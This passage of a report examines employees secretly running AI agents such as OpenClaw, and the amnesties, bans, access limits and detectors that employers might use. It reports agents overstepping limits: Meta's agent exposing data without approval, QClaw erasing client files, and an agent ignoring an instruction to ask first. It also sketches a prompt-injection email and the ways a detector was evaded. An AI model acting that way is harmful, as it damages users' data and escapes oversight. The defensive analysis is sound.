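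Some employers won't negotiate over AI at all. A union official in British Columbia told Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, that employers were "flat out refusing" because AI was changing too quickly. An arbitration ruling in Ontario also showed employers' resistance to AI terms, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). A short agreement with a fixed review date would partly address the concern about the pace of change. Agreements can also give employers something in return. The terms of an Irish public-service agreement described by Eurofound include cooperation with new technology such as AI.

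In the United States, unions represent few of the workers most likely to use agents. Axios reports that they cover 11.2% of all workers, but only 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. An employer without a union can still train its managers, ask staff which tools they want and promise not to lay people off, though its workers would mostly have to trust it to keep that promise.

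## Can protected reporting, approved tools and access limits work while jobs stay insecure?

An employer that can't promise job security can still change how frightened workers use AI agents, or limit the harm the agents can do. The methods come from aviation, hospitals and computer security, and none of the evidence below comes from testing them on workers who fear that AI will replace them.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

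In December 1974 TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning on to other airlines (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*).

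The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can use it to report hazards and near misses, including ones they caused. The reports go to the space agency NASA, which can't punish anyone, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can. NASA doesn't let the people who analyse the reports also work for the FAA or an airline.

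Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. Two experts read the report within three days and can call the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back without keeping a copy, so the reporter has proof of filing and NASA has no record of who they are. Staff remove names, companies and other identifying details before they add the report to a public database.

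Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency won't use a report to take action against anyone. If it learns of a violation some other way, it may still record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence if they sent NASA a report within ten days. This waiver covers only inadvertent violations by people with no other violation on record in the previous five years, and it excludes incidents that show a lack of competence. Accidents and crimes get no protection, and NASA forwards reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

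The FAA says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. By 2021 the system had issued more than 6,800 safety alerts and notices, so people do use it, although that number doesn't show what share of mistakes they report. The waiver covers only the FAA's penalties, so it doesn't stop an airline from dismissing a pilot whose mistake it discovers by other means.

### What would an amnesty for agents have to promise?

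An exact copy of the aviation system would solve only part of the purchasing employee's problem. The waiver would cover the misplaced price list, which was an accident. But it excludes deliberate violations, and the employee connected the agent on purpose. An employee who reported the near miss honestly would have to admit to the connection too. An amnesty for agents would therefore have to cover connections that workers made deliberately before a certain date, while still excluding acts like stealing data.

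Anonymity is also less useful for reports about AI agents than for aviation reports. Airlines can learn from a confusing chart without knowing which pilot misread it, but the IT department needs to know whose mailbox an agent is using in order to disconnect the agent. An employer could let an outside body collect anonymous reports of near misses, but it would have to protect identified workers who disclose that they have connected an agent.

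A promise not to punish workers might not be enough to get them to report their secret agents. In the earlier model, the insecure worker had an 86.2% chance of keeping the job with a secret agent that had broad access, and an 80% chance with one that had narrow access. If the company responds to a confession by narrowing the agent's access, confessing lowers the worker's chance of keeping the job by about six percentage points, even without punishment. The worker would gain from confessing only if the company provided an approved agent with at least about three quarters of the secret one's advantage in keeping the job.

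Suppose the approved agent were just as good, giving the worker an 88% chance. They would then come forward only if they thought the risk of losing their job for doing so was below 2%, the same as their risk of being caught if they kept quiet. A company that has just announced layoffs would struggle to convince anyone that the risk is that low.

Employees have good reasons not to believe such a company. Managers usually have some discretion over whom to lay off, so an employee could rarely prove that a confession had counted against them. In the Austrian records, workers who reported accidents were more likely to lose their jobs soon afterwards, whatever the reason. The employee would also reveal that an agent can clear the purchasing backlog in an evening, and managers could then conclude that they need fewer buyers without breaking their promise not to punish anyone.

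An employer could make its promise more believable by finishing the layoffs before the amnesty opens, or by setting the layoff criteria beforehand and letting an outside body check that it followed them. It could also write the promise into contracts. A company's first amnesty has no track record, whereas the FAA's restriction on using reports is part of a federal regulation and has been applied for decades.

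### Supervisors and clear procedures

Whether people report may depend more on their supervisor than on the company's policy. Probst (2015), in *Organizational safety climate and supervisor safety enforcement*, surveyed 1,238 employees in 33 organisations about workplace accidents. How supervisors enforced safety predicted the number of accidents employees left unreported more consistently than the organisation's safety climate did. Supervisors' enforcement mattered less in organisations with a good safety climate, perhaps because employees there had other reasons to think the company wanted to hear about accidents.

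The study compared employees at existing workplaces, so it doesn't show what would happen if a company changed how its supervisors behave. But it suggests that an amnesty could work in one department and fail in another. The employee might believe the company's announcement if the head of purchasing has always checked how people use data and helped to fix problems, but the announcement is unlikely to change much if that manager ignores the rules until something goes wrong and then looks for someone to blame.

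Research on hospital staff gives some reason to think that reporting can improve while jobs stay insecure. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* examined how often nurses failed to report contact with patients' blood and other fluids, which can transmit infections. Under-reporting was 30% more common among nurses without permanent jobs than among permanent staff. It was 56% more common among nurses who knew the reporting procedure only vaguely or not at all than among those who knew it. Each comparison was adjusted for the other factor, so knowing the procedure went with more reporting whether or not a nurse had a permanent job.

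Some nurses may have learned the procedure by reporting something, so explaining it may help less than it appears to. General training in biosafety made no clear difference. Short instructions on whom to call when an AI agent does something wrong could be more useful than another course on AI risks.

### Do bans remove the risk or hide it?

Many organisations banned OpenClaw. Three large South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, did so in February 2026, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). Around the same time, a Meta executive reportedly threatened to fire staff who used it on their work computers. Meta was also starting to judge its employees on their use of AI, so anyone who obeyed the ban still had to find another tool.

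Chinese state bodies followed in March. The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources, describes notices to government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks. Some barred staff from installing OpenClaw on office computers, or on personal phones that use the company's network. Others only required prior approval. Several organisations had to tell their superiors if they had already installed it, so that someone could check the software and perhaps remove it. This resembles an amnesty in asking for disclosure, but the story mentions no protection for the people who came forward.

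China was still promoting agents despite the restrictions. Several local governments were offering subsidies to companies that build on OpenClaw, and The Wire China reports a national goal for more than 70% of enterprises in sectors such as healthcare and manufacturing to use agents by 2027.

One argument for a ban is that an agent can't leak anything if nobody installs it, and OpenClaw was hard to make safe in early 2026. A ban also gives workers a clear rule, which many of them lacked. If the company also blocks the program, an honest but hurried employee can't install it by mistake. In the CSIRO interviews, the only organisation without shadow AI had blocked unapproved tools early, though this is a single case and its managers may have missed some use of it.

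The argument against banning agents is that employees will keep using them where the employer can't see. An employee can forward supplier emails to a private account and run the agent on a laptop at home. Canale and Soulis argue that an organisation that blocks agents before it can see them loses even its partial view. They cite a model of workers bringing their own AI to the office, in which a ban removed little of the organisation's risk. Like the model of the purchasing employee, this one depends on its assumptions, so it is weak evidence about real offices.

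Both sides could be right, because a ban can increase the share of users who hide their agents and still reduce the number of hidden agents. Suppose 100 employees each use one agent and 50 of them hide it. After a ban, 90% of the remaining users hide theirs. If 60 people stop, 36 of the remaining 40 hide their agents, which is fewer than before. If only 30 stop, 63 of the remaining 70 hide theirs, which is more than before. The total risk may have fallen even then, but the employer can now see only 7 agents and can't restrict the other 63.

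Workers who think an agent is the only thing saving their job would presumably be among the last to stop using it. A threat of dismissal also makes it riskier to admit a near miss. After a threat like the one at Meta, the purchasing employee would have to risk their job to warn a colleague about the price list. None of the reports on these bans includes a count of how many people obeyed, so it isn't clear which of the two cases is closer to what happened.

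Bans also seem to have lasted. Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that most organisations' IT departments still ban such agents by default, but he gives no figures and was promoting a version of OpenClaw that companies can manage centrally.

### Good official tools and a place to experiment

A ban on outside AI tools is easier to obey if the company provides approved tools that work. Lawrence's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports a survey for IBM of 1,000 American office workers who were familiar with AI tools. Only 22% relied exclusively on tools from their employer, and nearly 40% said they preferred outside tools because the features were better. IBM benefits from this finding because it sells AI tools to employers, but the finding agrees with the study of consultants, who hid their AI use more when their firm's own tools were poor.

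Better tools wouldn't satisfy everyone. A worker who hides an agent to keep an advantage over colleagues loses that advantage once everyone has the same agent. An official agent also leaves records, and a worker may worry that managers will use them to work out how much of the job the agent can do.

Official agents can also do damage. Mann reports in *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* that a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent similar to OpenClaw to look into a technical question. The agent then acted without approval and exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who weren't authorized to see it. Meta confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data. When an official agent causes a problem like this, the company at least knows the agent exists and can investigate.

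Singapore's IMDA recommends that workers who want to try something new use a separate device or cloud machine with no sensitive data on it. An employee could learn to use OpenClaw there with invented supplier emails and show a manager the results. This would help someone afraid of falling behind gain the skill without connecting a work account. IMDA warns that a container, which separates a program from the rest of a computer but shares part of its operating system, may not isolate an agent well enough by itself. A separate machine also stops being isolated when someone puts a working key on it, as the METR researcher did.

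Approval has to come quickly enough to help workers who fear losing their jobs. If the company will decide in four weeks whom to lay off and the IT department takes six to review an agent, such a worker gains nothing by asking. The IT department could approve a few low-risk uses in advance, such as reading one folder and writing drafts, and review only requests for more. Canale and Soulis list slow central IT departments among the well-known causes of shadow IT, so this should also help workers whose jobs are secure.

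### Limits that don't depend on the worker

All of these measures rely on workers to choose the safer option, but technical limits work the same way however frightened a worker is.

**Administrator approval for account links.** A company can set consent screens so that when an employee clicks "allow", the click sends a request to an administrator instead of granting access. This would probably have stopped the "Allow All" grant at Vercel, unless an administrator had approved it. The approval step doesn't affect an agent that uses a saved browser session or reads files on the employee's own computer.

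A stolen credential is much less useful if it expires within an hour and the thief can't renew it. IMDA goes further and advises against giving the agent any real credentials. Instead, the agent sends each request with a placeholder, and a separate program that handles outgoing traffic swaps in the real credential for that request only. An attacker who tricks the agent into revealing its credentials then gets only the placeholder.

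**Separate identities.** A company can give an agent its own account, with fewer permissions than the employee has. The company's logs can then show which of them opened a file, and the company can block the agent without locking out the employee. IMDA notes that common standards for such fine-grained agent permissions are still being developed, so some applications will offer only full access or none.

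**Confirmation of irreversible actions.** A consultant in Shanghai told The Wire China that when he asked QClaw, Tencent's tool for running OpenClaw, to sort his files into two folders, it permanently erased dozens of documents, including client reports. IMDA recommends that the system around the agent enforce confirmation, because an agent can bypass or lose a written instruction to ask first, as Summer Yue's did. To test this, IMDA suggests telling the agent to clean up a folder and checking that it stops before deleting anything.

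The experiments on permission requests suggest that people will approve most of what they see, so confirmation works best when it is rare. Making an action reversible, where possible, is safer than asking for confirmation. A company can keep deleted files for 30 days, or hold each outgoing email for ten minutes, without asking anyone for a decision.

### The purchasing task with least privilege

The employee's task has two parts, comparing quotes and writing to suppliers, which need different access. The IT department could set up a separate agent account and sort incoming mail from known suppliers into one folder per supplier. The agent would then do the two parts in separate runs.

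| | Comparing quotes | Writing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Can read | All current quotes and the old contracts | One supplier's emails and contract, and the price the employee has chosen to offer |
| Can write | One spreadsheet | Drafts to that supplier |
| Can't do | Write or send email, delete files | Open other suppliers' folders, send email, delete files |
| Access ends | When the spreadsheet is ready | When the draft is ready |

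Suppose a supplier offers valves at €14. In the first run, the agent finds two rival quotes at €12.50 and €13 and last year's contract at €13.20. It puts them in the spreadsheet, and the employee checks the figures and decides to offer €12.80. In the second run, the agent drafts a letter offering the supplier that price, and the employee reads and sends it.

Separating the suppliers' folders prevents the agent from attaching one supplier's price list to a letter to a competing supplier, because it can't open both folders while it is writing. Restricting the agent to drafts would not have prevented the original near miss, since the mistake was already in a draft.

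An attacker would also get less. If a fake supplier's email told the agent to forward every contract to an outside address, the agent could not send anything during either run. The company would still have to block all other outgoing connections except the one to the model. The attacker might get the agent to record a false price in the spreadsheet, so the employee should check it against the original quotes. The letter could also contain an ordinary mistake, and a tired employee might send it unread.

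This setup takes more work than clicking "allow", but the IT department only has to do it once for all the buyers. The employee would still spend time reading and sending letters, so the unrestricted agent would be somewhat faster. A determined employee could also take the data home and use that agent there.

### A detector that informs the user

The remaining problem is finding agents that workers have already connected. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis built a detector that opens a window on the employee's screen when it finds an unapproved agent, but doesn't block the agent. The window lists the tools the detector found, links to the company's AI policy and gives an address for questions. The employee can dismiss it only by ticking a box, and it comes back after every hourly scan until the agent is gone.

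Agents are hard to tell from ordinary software because many programs that developers use every day also contact online services and run commands. The detector therefore looks for a program that runs commands and contacts a known AI provider's service. It also checks settings, installed programs and a few other traces.

Canale and Soulis tested it five times on one Windows laptop. They wrote 12 simple agents that contacted real AI services but did no real work, and three scripts that behaved exactly like agents but contacted services unrelated to AI.

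| On the laptop | What the detector did |
|---|---|
| 12 agents | Caught ten in every run and two in three runs out of five |
| 3 pieces of AI software that weren't full agents | Caught all of them in every run |
| 3 scripts that imitated agents, and 6 ordinary tasks | Raised no false alarms |
| An agent that reached its model through an unknown intermediary | Missed it |
| An agent that ran for five seconds | Missed it |
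| An agent inside a virtual Linux machine on the laptop | Missed it |

Two simpler detectors, which looked only at behaviour, each raised a false alarm on four of the nine harmless programs, including all three imitations.

These results make the detector look better than it is. Its makers changed two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same tests, and each scan ran within seconds of an agent starting. Some AI providers share internet addresses with other services, and the detector could identify a connection to these providers for at most the first five minutes. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps such a connection open for an hour.

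The larger limitation for frightened workers is that Canale and Soulis designed the detector for well-meaning employees who don't hide their agents, and they accept that it can't beat someone who does. The purchasing employee, who signed up one evening without thinking about detection, might well see the notice. An employee who fears dismissal could move the agent to a home computer the same day. The tests involved no employees, so they don't show whether people respond to the notice by disconnecting the agent, asking for approval or hiding it better.

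### When monitoring adds to the fear

An employee may not see the notice as friendly information, because the detector also sends a record to the company's security staff, and the record of the employee's tick includes their user account. Canale and Soulis point out that hourly findings add up to a timeline of when someone works with an agent. A manager could use that timeline to help identify whose work an agent could take over.

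Meta's monitoring of its employees shows how much the purpose of monitoring matters. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes a programme that records employees' computer use to train agents. In a memo about the programme, chief technology officer Bosworth described a future in which agents would handle most tasks and people would guide and check them. Meta says it won't use the data in performance reviews. Employees' reported questions were mainly about privacy, since the tool can record what they do in Gmail, but some probably also wondered about their jobs.

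A check on access needs much less information than that. The security team only has to know which agent is connected to which account and what it can do there. The company could withhold the results from line managers and delete them once someone has fixed the connection. Canale and Soulis leave each company to decide how long to keep the detector's records and who may search them.

The law sometimes requires openness as well. In France, an employer must tell workers about such a system before it collects information on them, and a company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council first. Canale and Soulis also recommend starting in a silent mode, which shows no notices while the company corrects false alarms. A company can still announce the scans before starting this mode. If employees discover unannounced scans during a round of layoffs, few are likely to believe the purpose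 was only security.
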